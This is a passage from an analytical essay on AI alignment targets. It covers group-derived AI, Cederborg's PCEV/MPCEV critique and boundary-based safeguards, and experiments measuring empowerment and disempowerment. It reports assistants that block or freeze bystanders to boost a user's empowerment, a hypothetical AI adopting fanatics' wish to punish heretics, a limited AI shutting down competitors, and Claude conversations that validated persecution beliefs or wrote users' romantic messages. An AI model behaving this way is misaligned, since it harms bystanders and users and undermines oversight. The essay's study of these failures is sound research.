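If protecting individuals doesn't preserve the valley's language, a designer could try to protect the valley as a whole. Critch's examples of boundaries include national borders and lasting separations between social groups. Ngo also wants nations and cultures to keep their autonomy, partly because others can learn from their experiments. For example, people worried about falling birth rates often discuss the Amish. Under this approach, the valley could keep out AI-made films, much as a cell keeps out toxins.

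But someone has to decide on the valley's behalf, and the answer can depend on where we draw its boundary. Suppose a country has ten million people, one million of whom live in a region that includes the valley. In the region, 60% want to keep AI-made media out, compared with 20% elsewhere. The region includes a city of 300,000 people, where 40% want to keep it out. Steve's daughter Ann lives in the city.

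| Who decides by majority vote | Share who want to keep AI media out | Can Ann watch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 24% | Yes |
| The region | 60% | No |
| The city | 40% | Yes |

Critch's formulas apply equally to all three. Most such lines are the result of history and force, so an AI that treated them as natural boundaries would take sides in old disputes.

Ann's position is the harder problem, and courts have already faced it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected in part because the Court hadn't asked most of the children what they wanted. Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe, accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. A mother named Julia Martinez sued, and in 1978 the Court decided that federal courts couldn't hear her case against the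 tribe. Outsiders had good reasons to stay out of both communities, but each decision to stay out also gave one side of an internal disagreement what it wanted.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguishes protecting a group against outsiders from letting it restrict its own members. He supports the first and mostly opposes the second. A group-derived AI could follow the same rule, including for families and friendships. The valley could then tell the AI not to buy up its land or replace its school, but it could not tell the AI to stop Ann from watching films in her own home.

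Films don't fit this rule neatly, because they come from outside and Ann wants them. One of Ngo's critics made a similar point about tariffs, which may protect a nation's independence but also restrict what each citizen can buy. In the singing example, all the damage came from choices made by the valley's own families, so a boundary that saved the singing would have to keep them from staying at home.

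Members need to be able to leave, but Ann might lose her friends and her job if she does, and leaving doesn't help her if she wants to stay and change the rules. If enough people leave, the language dies out anyway. An AI could still make the language easier to keep by paying for teachers, or by recording the last fluent speakers so that others can revive it. Hebrew returned to everyday speech after many centuries of use mainly in prayer and writing. Measures like these belong to the shared state, so the valley's residents have to compete with everyone else for the money.

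### People who don't exist yet

People who don't exist yet have no skin, thoughts or home, so they have no personal boundaries for an AI to identify or respect. We might expect the AI to protect them in advance, as a builder puts a railing on a balcony for whoever will live there. But the AI's choices also affect which people will exist.

Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit thought few of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars, because they changed who met whom, and when.

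The effect spreads quickly. Suppose a policy changes the timing of one conception in ten in every generation. A child is the same person with or without the policy only if both parents are the same people and the policy didn't change when the child was conceived. If p is the share of one generation who are the same people either way, and they pair up at random, the share in the next generation is 0.9 × p². Starting from 1, the shares are 0.9, 0.73, 0.48, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.001. In the sixth generation, about one person in 760 would have existed without the policy.

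Suppose the AI has two plans for the valley's underground water. Each changes where people work and when they have children, so by 2200 the two plans lead to entirely different populations. The scores measure how well people's lives go, and a life scored 4 is hard but worth living.

| Plan | People alive now | People alive in 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Use up the water | 7 | One set of people, at 4 |
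| Conserve it | 6 | A different set of people, at 8 |

Everyone alive now prefers to use up the water. The people who live at a welfare level of 4 in 2200 are not made worse off, because they would never have existed if the water had been conserved. The people who would have lived at 8 never exist, so they lose nothing. An AI limited to Pareto improvements could therefore switch from conserving the water to using it up. The measure of harm that Richens and colleagues propose doesn't help, because it compares how well a person does with how they would have done under a default, and the people who live at 4 don't exist under the default.

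Parfit responded by comparing outcomes without asking who is in them. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. A designer can write protections in the same impersonal form. The AI would have to ensure that whoever is alive in 2200 has a protected zone, clean water and enough food, just as the railing protects any child who comes to live in the building. This rules out the first plan if it leaves people without enough water.

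Such a rule doesn't determine how many people there should be. If nobody is alive in 2200, nobody is thirsty and nobody's boundaries are violated, so an empty future satisfies the rule perfectly. The AI couldn't sterilise people to bring this about, because doing so would violate their boundaries. But if everyone chose not to have children, the rule would give the AI no reason to object. A designer who does object needs a separate view about whether it is good for more people to exist.

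### Rival wishes for a single future

People alive today also have wishes about the far future that have nothing to do with their own descendants. Suppose Carol wants humanity to leave every other star system wild, and Bob wants to fill them all with people who share his religion. Their dispute has the same structure as the one over the monument's roof, because both want a say over the same thing, in this case everything that will ever happen beyond the Earth.

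Critch has suggested that respect for boundaries may be common far beyond Earth. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he considers civilisations that can't communicate but can reason about one another. If each can roughly predict what the others would do in return for its own actions, they can in a sense trade and even settle on norms. Each civilisation also has some influence over what this "acausal society" values. Common values are an obvious point for everyone to agree on, so they become the standard. Critch guesses that values about respecting boundaries are "probably pretty normal" in such a society, in a passage that Lakin included in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He says that a full answer is beyond him.

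*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* takes Critch to mean that norms of respecting boundaries should tend to arise independently, and looks for support in game theory. This remains a hypothesis because no one can check it against the behaviour of distant civilisations.

Critch's hypothesis, even if correct, covers only how civilisations treat one another. Two civilisations could respect each other's borders while one leaves its stars wild and the other fills them with temples. Even if Carol and Bob both accept the norm, they still disagree about the stars that nobody owns yet.

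In the comments on *acausal normalcy*, Critch makes the related point that you need to know where one party ends and the next begins before you can combine everyone's wishes into one overall goal. Suppose the AI adds scores within a group and multiplies the totals of different groups. One plan for the future scores 1 for Steve, 9 for Bob and 4 for Carol, and another scores 4 for each of them. If Steve and Bob form a group, the first plan wins by (1 + 9) × 4 = 40 to (4 + 4) × 4 = 32. If Bob and Carol form the group instead, everyone's individual scores stay the same, but the second plan wins by 4 × (4 + 4) = 32 to 1 × (9 + 4) = 13. A designer therefore can't avoid drawing boundaries by asking the AI to work out what humanity as a whole wants.

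### Dividing the future

One way to avoid choosing between Carol and Bob is to give each of them part of the future. Goldstein and Salib report that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have raised, but not endorsed, the idea of sharing the resources of space equally among all present and future people. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, or about twelve for each person alive today.

This is excellent for Steve, because a single planet is more than enough for a community that speaks his language, provided enough other people want to live there. Carol does much worse, because she can keep her twelve stars wild but other people develop the rest. She gets about one part in eight billion of what she wants if she values each wild star equally, and nothing if she values only an entirely untouched sky.

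Trade might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that it won't if both parties want as much as possible and don't care when they get it, since one can gain a star only if the other loses it. Goldstein and Salib reply that people can still specialise. One civilisation could design better engines and another better computers, and both could then do more with what they have. This helps Bob build temples faster, but it doesn't help Carol, who wants to do nothing.

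Future people make the division harder. If people alive today take everything, those born later depend on gifts. If the AI reserves an equal share for each person who will ever live, anyone can get more of the galaxy for their own cause by creating more people. Bob could have an AI produce a billion digital believers, each entitled to a share. Goldstein and Salib see the same danger in giving every AI a vote, and suggest capping the total voting power of AIs or limiting how fast they can reproduce. A cap on shares would also have to cover humans with very large families, which means deciding whose children are entitled to a share.

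### Keeping the question open

Goldstein and Salib want markets and democracy to continue indefinitely, with changes to accommodate AIs, so that each generation can correct the last one's mistakes. They would rather not decide now what the future should contain. Carol could buy stars, campaign for a law that protects them, and try to persuade Bob, but even if she won many times, no win would be permanent.

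They also expect people's values to improve through argument. People who isolate themselves to avoid an unwelcome moral truth may die without passing on their views, while those who try to spread their views risk hearing a better argument. This is less reassuring about space, where a group could take everything it needs and live for a very long time without talking to outsiders.

Leaving a question open doesn't treat all answers equally if some of them are irreversible. Once Bob wins a vote to develop the wild stars, Carol can't reverse it, so she has to win in every generation. If each generation has only a 1% chance of voting for development, the probability that the stars stay wild is about 37% over a hundred generations and below 1% over five hundred.

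Goldstein and Salib discuss the opposite danger, that one set of values could permanently control the future. They note that the best-known argument for this assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections and separate branches of government help prevent one. Rival groups could instead agree on a permanent settlement and have AIs enforce it, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that people would choose this over ordinary laws and contracts. But Carol has an obvious reason to choose a permanent settlement, because an ordinary law protects her stars only until the next vote.

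### Aiming for a good starting point

MacAskill himself proposes a middle course. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation, he describes "viatopia" as an intermediate stage at which society is on track for something close to the best possible future without yet needing to know what that future is. He would pursue things useful for many possible futures, such as peace, scientific knowledge and better ways of deciding together, and keep options open. He doubts that markets and competition between countries would lead to anything nearly as good if people let events take their course. Goldstein and Salib trust markets more, as long as a democracy governs them.

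Goldstein and Salib also object to MacAskill's formal definition, under which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good values could seize power, with a 20% chance of reaching a society worth 50% of the best, while a liberal society would be certain to reach 45%. The seizure has an expected value of only 10%, but it is the only option with a chance of reaching the threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option MacAskill's view recommends. He could reasonably answer that a gamble worth 10% isn't on track for a good outcome, but a designer who gave an AI the threshold as a target would have to rule the gamble out explicitly.

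A wish about the whole future causes a different problem for the definition. Suppose Steve joins the dispute and wants every inhabited world to speak his language. He, Bob and Carol now want three incompatible futures, and each counts their own as worth 100% and the other two as worth nothing. In any intermediate state, the chances of the three futures add up to at most 100%, so they can't all be 50% or more, and no society is a viatopia by all three standards. MacAskill's definition refers to what is really best, which may differ from what any of them thinks. But an AI that had to recognise a viatopia would still need a way to find out what is really best, and at least two of the three would reject its answer.

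The idea is more useful as a reason to delay irreversible actions. A designer could require much wider agreement for developing a distant star than for changing a tax, which would give Carol more protection than an ordinary vote. But delay favors Carol, because it keeps the stars as she wants them while the expansion of the universe puts more of them permanently out of Bob's reach each year. Toby Ord and MacAskill have suggested that humanity might spend centuries reflecting before it does anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before the world changed greatly might have to stop its people from getting richer in the meantime.

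## Protecting a person from goals the AI adopts from others

Delaying irreversible decisions does little for Steve if the AI already wants to hurt him. A group-derived AI could pick up that goal from people like Bob, who considers Steve a heretic. In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, Cederborg argues that a boundary alone can't reliably protect Steve from such an AI:

1. The AI can think of strategies that no human designer could think of.
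2. Somebody can hurt Steve without violating his boundary, for example by secretly tormenting minds he would care about.
3. So an AI that wants to hurt Steve will find a way, even if it also wants never to violate his boundary.
4. To be reliable, Steve's protection must therefore prevent the AI from wanting to hurt him.
5. The AI acquires its goals about Steve at the preference adoption step, and a protection that doesn't reach this step can't keep cruel goals out.
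6. So Steve's protection must cover the decision about which preferences concerning him the AI adopts.

Cederborg calls this the Extended Membrane feature. He claims that any reliable protection needs it, but not that it is enough.

Cederborg accepts that designers could ban the secret torment of created minds. But he compares the boundary to a box that people have built to contain a clever AI. Closing every gap that people can find doesn't help much if the AI can find others.

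The word "reliable" matters in the fourth step because a boundary with gaps could still be worth having, even if nobody should depend on it. If a boundary and a guaranteed minimum stop a hostile AI from injuring Steve, altering his thoughts or starving him, the AI may still find some way to hurt him, but probably not one as bad as those.

At the last step, designers could also make the AI ignore every preference about other people, which would keep Bob's hatred out without giving Steve any say. Cederborg distrusts attempts to exclude particular kinds of preference, such as hostile ones, because people have too many different reasons for wanting heretics to suffer. Ignoring all such preferences avoids that problem, but it also discards the wishes of a depressed patient's family.

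### Restricting goals instead of outcomes

A protected zone restricts outcomes, whereas the Extended Membrane feature restricts which goals the AI adopts, so everyone can have it at once.

Suppose the AI collects everyone's preferences before it settles on its goals. Steve decides whether it may adopt Bob's preferences about Steve, and whether it may adopt Carol's. Bob and Carol likewise each decide whether it may adopt each of the other two people's preferences about them. The AI can follow any of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of these six yes-or-no decisions. If Steve forbids the AI to adopt Bob's wish to punish him, neither Bob nor Carol can contradict that decision, because neither decides about preferences concerning Steve.

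The monument example shows why this isn't enough. Carol's wish for a roof doesn't refer to any person, so the AI can adopt it without asking Steve. Once the roof is up, Steve may wish that the AI had never existed, even though hurting him was never its goal.

Cederborg uses Gregg, who wants the AI to punish all heretics, to explain how a necessary condition can be useful without being sufficient. Gregg would be appalled by any AI that was safe for most people, so his disapproval is a necessary condition of safety. An AI that tortured everybody would also meet this condition, since Gregg doesn't want believers to suffer. Designers therefore learn very little from his disapproval, but his clear approval is a good reason to reject a design. They could similarly reject any boundary that clearly doesn't cover the preference adoption step, even if there are many designs they can't classify.

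### How a few fanatics could dominate a negotiation

Cederborg examines the parliamentary version of CEV, which he calls PCEV, to show that a reasonable-looking design can end up with cruel goals. Each person has a delegate who represents what that person would want after CEV's idealisation. The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do.

PCEV relies on the lottery-backed bargaining that gives cruel people extra leverage. The lottery comes from a method for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In that method, as *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* explains, delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins.

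Suppose 1% of people are fanatics who regard everybody else as a heretic. The delegates consider three plans:

| Plan | Score for each heretic | Score for each fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| A good life for everyone | 10 | 0 |
| A lesser punishment for heretics | −90 | 50 |
| The maximum punishment for heretics | −10,000 | 100 |

If they can't agree, 99% vote for the good life and 1% vote for the maximum punishment. The heretics' delegates, who believe in the lottery, expect a score of

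0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90.1

The lesser punishment gives each heretic −90, which is slightly better. The fanatics' delegates expect 0.01 × 100 = 1 without a deal and get 50 with one. So everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

But no lottery would have been held. If the heretics' delegates had refused the deal, the good life would have won with 99% of the votes. They gave in because the rules required them to take the threat of a lottery seriously.

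A more inventive AI makes this worse, because it can devise a harsher maximum punishment. If that punishment scored −1,000,000, the heretics' delegates would accept any outcome that scored above −9,990.1. In Cederborg's example in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, even the *lesser* punishment includes creating a quadrillion minds for each heretic to care about and tormenting them all.

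A commenter on that essay objected that this resembles "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody gets their way by threatening an enormous but extremely unlikely loss. The commenter thought that human preferences have limits, so the two punishments would seem about equally bad and the threat would fail. Such limits would reduce the fanatics' power. If no outcome can score below −100, the heretics' delegates will accept nothing worse than 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. They may still give up 1.1 of the good life's 10 points, but nobody ends up in agony.

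Cederborg replied that a chance of one in a hundred isn't extremely small, and that a clever AI could invent something far worse than any punishment a human could comprehend. He also described a version with less extreme scores, in which the fanatics offer to spare any heretic who converts. Those who accept vote to punish the rest because this is their only sure way to escape punishment.

Someone with this kind of influence may be hard to recognise beforehand. Cederborg imagines two animal-rights campaigners who sound the same in every debate. One wants animals to stop suffering. The other wants people to have the right morality. When the second campaigner discovers that the facts about factory farming don't change people's minds, he or she wants the AI to punish those people. PCEV would give the second campaigner more power than a large number of people like the first.

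Removing the lottery would take away this power, but, as Cederborg notes, any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

### Giving each person a say over preferences about them

Cederborg's alternative, MPCEV, adds one rule to PCEV. The AI takes a preference about any person into account only if the preference counts as concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. Cederborg offers MPCEV as one example from a large range of possible designs.

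In the example above, the fanatics' wish to punish heretics is not concern for the heretics' well-being, and the heretics don't approve of it. The AI therefore ignores that wish. The fanatics' delegates then have nothing to threaten anyone with, so the good life is the outcome chosen.

The same commenter had suggested two other protections. People could have the AI delete all knowledge of them from other people's minds, and nobody would have to remain in an outcome without their consent. Cederborg thinks neither would stop the fanatics, who object to any AI that lets heretics go unpunished, whether or not they remember who the heretics are. The AI could also torment newly created minds after the original heretics had gone.

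Both halves of the MPCEV rule need more work. The first lets in concern for Steve's well-being even if he rejects it, which helps when he is too depressed to want treatment. But it might also let in Bob's wish to save Steve's soul by making him miserable. Cederborg says the rule works on any common-sense reading of its terms, and most people would agree that torture isn't concern for someone's well-being. It is less clear whether forcing Steve to give up alcohol or return to his family's religion would count as concern on a common-sense reading.

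The second half depends on what Steve *would* approve of, so the AI may have to predict his answer instead of asking him. It could predict what an idealised Steve would say, but the idealised Steve might approve of things the real Steve would hate. If Steve is able to answer, it would be safer to ask him.

Cederborg draws a much broader conclusion from PCEV. He argues that whenever an AI does what a large group wants, other people's wishes far outweigh Steve's, even about how the AI should treat Steve. He considers this a decisive reason for almost anyone to oppose launching such an AI, whatever its other details. In his view, MPCEV no longer does what a group wants.

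Cederborg's example doesn't show that every design without a safeguard would probably hurt Steve. It shows how one voting rule lets a few cruel people dominate everyone else, but another rule might give most of the influence to people who mildly wish Steve well. People can also be safe without influence, as airline passengers usually are despite having no meaningful influence over the pilot. Cederborg's best reply is that people considered PCEV for years without noticing its flaw, so a design in which nobody has found a flaw may still have one. That is a strong reason to give Steve a safeguard, but it doesn't show that he would probably be hurt without one.

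### Which preferences are about Steve

The safeguard depends on how the AI decides whether a preference refers to Steve. None of these four preferences mentions him by name:

| What somebody wants | How it affects Steve |
|---|---|
| Gregg wants the AI to punish all heretics | Steve is a heretic |
| Gregg wants an ethical AI to be in charge | Gregg thinks an ethical AI would punish Steve |
| Carol wants the police to fine people who speed through the village | Steve speeds |
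| Carol wants a reservoir in the valley | Steve's house is there |

If only preferences that name Steve count as being about him, the AI can adopt all four, and Gregg gets the punishment he wants. If every preference that would affect Steve counts, he has a say over all four, including the reservoir. But the reservoir would affect thousands of people, and each of them would need the same say, so any one of them could veto it. The more broadly we define "about Steve", the more a restriction on goals works like a restriction on outcomes.

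One way to draw the line is to ask whether the person would be just as satisfied if the AI left Steve unaffected. Carol would be, if the AI could build her reservoir somewhere else or protect Steve's house with a dam. Gregg wouldn't be satisfied if the AI punished every heretic except Steve. By this test, his wish for an ethical AI is also about Steve, because he wouldn't consider an AI ethical if it spared Steve. Philosophers draw a similar line between harm somebody intends and harm they merely foresee.

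An AI could apply this test only if it understood why people want things, and people sometimes don't know their own motives. Bob may want the reservoir partly because it would drive Steve out of the valley. People who know the rule also have a reason to present their grudges as practical projects.

When a preference is about two people, the AI should take it into account only if both approve. If one approval were enough, Steve would have no protection from anyone who could include a willing partner in their plans. Bob could want Steve to work for him as an unpaid servant, which is a preference about both of them, and Bob would approve. But requiring both approvals also lets Steve block wishes about money he owes. Suppose Tom lent Steve money, and Carol wants Steve to pay him back. Steve can block Carol's wish even if Tom approves of the AI taking it into account. He can also block Tom's own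 wish to be repaid, because that wish is partly about Steve. Tom then has to rely on a contract or on property law.

The AI can divide some preferences about many people into separate preferences about each one. If Carol wants everybody in the valley to have a yearly medical check-up, the AI can adopt her wish for the people who approve and drop it for the rest. Steve's wish for everybody to speak the old language is harder to divide, because each speaker needs others to talk to. If the AI required everyone's approval before adopting Steve's wish, one refusal would block it.

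### Harm from goals that mention nobody

Carol's reservoir could still drown Steve. An AI that cared only about storing water would have no wish to hurt him, but it would have no reason to save him either. The Extended Membrane feature doesn't cover this, so Steve also needs his protected zone and guaranteed minimum.

Those limits work better against an indifferent AI than against a hostile one. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to ruin Steve without violating his boundary, and the designers have blocked 990. A hostile AI needs to find only one of the other ten. An indifferent AI that is building a reservoir will use one only if it happens to make the project easier. If each of the ten has an independent 1% chance of making the project easier, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

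But a group-derived AI would have far more than one project. With a hundred projects like this, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.99%. So Cederborg's first premise, that the AI is more inventive than the designers, creates a problem even when nobody wants to harm Steve. However, the designers can fix unintended harm as they discover it. If they block one gap, an indifferent AI may well build its reservoir some harmless way, whereas a hostile AI will look for another gap.

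### Whether a meaningful influence is a veto

The MPCEV rule gives Steve a veto over preferences that don't count as concern for his well-being. Suppose he burgles Carol's house, and the whole village wants him to go to prison for a year, for Carol's sake or for justice. Steve doesn't approve, so the AI ignores their preference.

The AI can still stop the burglary under the veto, because Carol's house belongs to her protected zone and the AI protects it regardless of anyone's preferences about Steve. The village can also still hold a trial, since the veto restricts only the AI's goals. But if the AI also protects Steve's body and home from everyone else, it may have to stop the police from arresting him. The designer would need a separate rule about when a court may override a person's zone.

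Steve may also have approved of a law that sends burglars to prison before he became one, because it protected his own house. The AI could hold him to that approval. However, everyone would then have a reason to approve of prison for all burglars except themselves. To prevent this, the AI could pursue burglars only on behalf of people who accept the same law for themselves. Most people would probably accept it, but someone who owns nothing worth stealing might refuse.

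A weaker kind of influence would avoid the problem with crime, but might not protect Steve from fanatics. Suppose he gets half the votes on questions about himself, everyone else shares the other half, and the delegates bargain as they do in PCEV. The fanatics, who make up 1% of the others, then have 0.5% of the votes. With the scores from the earlier table, Steve's delegate expects

0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × (−10,000) = −40.05

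This is better than −90.1, but his delegate would still agree to something horrible. Even if Steve had 99% of the votes, a maximum punishment of −1,000,000 would bring his expected score back down to about −90. In this kind of negotiation, only a veto removes the threat completely.

A weaker safeguard might be enough under a different voting rule, such as one where the AI adopts a preference about Steve only if at least 90% of people share it. The village could then send burglars to prison if nearly everyone agreed, while a few fanatics would have no influence. But this protects Steve only while he isn't widely hated, and it gives him no more say over his own treatment than anyone else has.

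### Whether anyone will build such an AI

Cederborg's argument applies only to a powerful AI that derives its goals from a group. He has said that boundaries might still be good safety measures where no clever AI already has the goal of hurting anyone. Davidad's plan uses boundaries to check the proposals of a confined AI that doesn't adopt the population's goals, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it. Designers would still have to worry about gaps in the specification.

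Several people in the forum discussions would rather avoid the dangerous case. A commenter on *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* wanted a democratic world government to use powerful AI tools to block superintelligence while alignment research continued. The commenter also thought corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it, was a more promising safeguard than a boundary. Under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argued that the first very capable systems will probably follow instructions. He added that their builders would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than one that serves everybody's.

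This seems a fair prediction about the first systems. Cederborg replies that such an AI could be a step towards a group-derived one, and that the standard plan for CEV already begins with a more limited AI. Whoever controls the limited AI could later use it to launch something like PCEV. They might add personal boundaries as a precaution against hidden flaws in their design. If the boundaries didn't cover preference adoption, the resulting AI could want to hurt people and do so while respecting everyone's boundary.

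Cederborg thinks asking the limited AI which design to choose would be risky, because people disagree about how to combine everyone's wishes, and intelligence alone can't settle which method is right. If the AI must explain each option until its operator understands it, explaining a moral theory that well might amount to converting the operator to it. The commenter who favoured corrigibility agreed that preventing manipulation is one of its more fragile parts.

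Cederborg compares his work to designing a bulletproof vest for somebody who may walk into a gunfight. The vest is worth having if you can't persuade them to stay away, though it won't win the fight or stop a shot to the head. Another commenter doubted that the final goals of a real superintelligence would be nearly as clean and analysable as PCEV. If the commenter is right, designers may find it hard to tell which preferences about Steve the AI has adopted, let alone give him a say over them.

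Herd agreed with most of Cederborg's reply, but considered a pause in AI development too unlikely to be worth planning for. Cederborg answered that his argument doesn't need a pause, because a limited AI that shut down its competitors would leave people with the same choice. He also doubted that people would have long to make that choice. For example, the UN Security Council might control the limited AI, and its five permanent members might have agreed on a design for a group-derived AI but want more time to check it. If a new political movement looked likely to take over one of the five governments, the other four could soon lose that government's vote permanently. They would then have a strong reason to launch the design immediately, before anyone had finished checking it for flaws.

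## Testing whether a system respects people's boundaries

Governments deciding in a hurry whether to launch a group-derived AI would need tests that someone had already built and tried. The natural candidate is Critch's infiltration, which measures, in bits, how much information bypasses a person's senses. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines it, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* presents a simpler version and refers readers to Critch for the rigorous one. To calculate infiltration for one person, an experimenter would need the probabilities of that person's thoughts and of everything around them, across many possible histories. It is unclear whether anyone has calculated it, or a similar measure, for a trained system that acts around people.

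Researchers have instead measured things that are easier to observe. They have trained simulated helpers, graded chatbots' answers, searched real conversations for signs of harm, and tested how far an AI can change people's minds.

### Measuring what a person can bring about

In the technical sense, a person's empowerment is how much their actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 using mutual information, which Critch also uses:

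Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I( A ; S_T | s )

Here, s is the present situation, A is a sequence of T moves, S_T is the situation after those moves, and p(a) describes how the person picks their moves. If every move works as intended, the formula gives log₂ of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Outcomes that depend only on luck don't count, so if the floor is so slippery that Steve slides to a random square whatever he does, his empowerment is zero even though he could end up in many places.

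Suppose Steve and Carol each have a one-square room that opens onto a shared hall, two squares by two. Each can enter the hall and their own room but not the other's room. For each person, we take log₂ of the number of squares they can reach within three moves. A crate fills the square outside Steve's door, so he can reach only his own room, which gives log₂ 1 = 0. Carol can reach her room and the three free squares of the hall, which gives log₂ 4 = 2.

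| Where a robot leaves the crate | Steve's empowerment | Carol's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Steve's door | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Outside Carol's door | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| In the corner away from both doors | 2 bits | 2 bits |

A robot whose only objective is to maximise Steve's empowerment will move the crate, but nothing in that objective favours the corner over Carol's door.

Like infiltration, empowerment can be measured without knowing what Steve wants. But infiltration measures influence that goes into Steve, while empowerment measures his influence on the world. Enclosing his house in concrete causes no infiltration but leaves him with little empowerment, so only the empowerment measure reflects the harm. Conversely, an AI that secretly implanted a device in Steve's legs to make him faster would violate his boundary but increase his empowerment.

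### Helping one person at another's expense

Earlier experiments with assistants of this kind usually included only the person the assistant was meant to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In the basic version, a user and a bystander each have to touch a key and then reach a star in a small grid. They aren't competing, since both can stand on the star at once. The assistant doesn't know their goals. It learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment, which it estimates by assuming that the user moves at random.

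In one layout, the assistant can push and pull boxes. It learns to push a box into a narrow hallway, blocking the bystander's way out, and never pulls it back. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had moved aside. Yang and colleagues got the same result with three simpler objectives, such as counting the places the user can reach. They also made 110 versions of the layout by moving the key and the star, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

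An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much, so making a system weaker doesn't necessarily make it safer for other people. A third assistant had no body but could move any box, and a fourth could also freeze the bystander in place for four steps. The fourth assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on because this increased the user's empowerment, even though nobody rewarded it for freezing anyone.

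A boundary-based objective would treat the frozen bystander and the blocked hallway differently. Suppose the bystander has decided to step forward, and the assistant freezes her at random half the time. Someone who knows her thoughts and perceptions, but not what the assistant will do, has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she will move, so infiltration is 1 bit. When the box blocks the hallway, she still moves her legs as she decides, and the box only changes where walking gets her. The hallway is part of the shared state, so infiltration is 0.

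Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, which helped the bystander more than they had expected. In the 106 harmful layouts, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward than before. With more people, small gains for many could again outweigh a large loss for one.

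The people in these experiments are simple programs that take the shortest route to their goals, and they can't ask the assistant to move the box. Yang and colleagues designed the first layouts around a bottleneck, with the user trapped in a corner. A revised version of the paper adds 400 generated five-by-five grids, in which the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on the set-up. This is better evidence that the problem is general, though the generator still placed the user where boxes could trap them. The experiments show that an assistant can harm a bystander without a hostile goal, but not how often this would happen in a hospital or a home.

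### How chatbots treat a user's decisions

A chatbot affects people through what it tells them, so a test has to look at its replies. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their own future through their actions. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model graded every reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

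| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Considers giving up money for an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for help with coursework, but not for the answer | 33.5% |
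| Maintaining social boundaries | Asks the model to become a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | 24.2% |

A developer's models could do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, but they had the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Models lost points on that measure for steering people with unusual values towards the conventional choice. This seems closer to a boundary violation than most of the other faults, because such steering aims to replace the person's own values.

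The test of social boundaries has less to do with Critch's idea. It uses "boundary" in the everyday sense and gives a model a higher score for refusing a relationship that the user has requested. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. If Steve wants an AI companion and the model agrees, he has let it across his boundary by his own decision. The relationship may still be bad for him, but a designer who penalises it is judging what is good for Steve.

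Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to grade some of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the grading model's agreement with the average person was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32. The raters often disagreed about whether a reply respected the person, although Critch had hoped that outsiders with the same data would find the same boundary.

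Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a ranking or as targets for developers. Each test is a single message in English, so it can't show whether somebody gradually comes to rely on a model. Developers have since released many new models, and the drop from 93.5% to 12.7% shows that an old score doesn't reliably predict how a new model will score.

### What happens in real conversations

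Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify and summarise the conversations, which protected users' privacy. By their definition, an AI disempowers someone if it makes that person's beliefs less accurate, or makes their value judgements or actions depart from their own values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

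In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users seem to have sent them almost unchanged.

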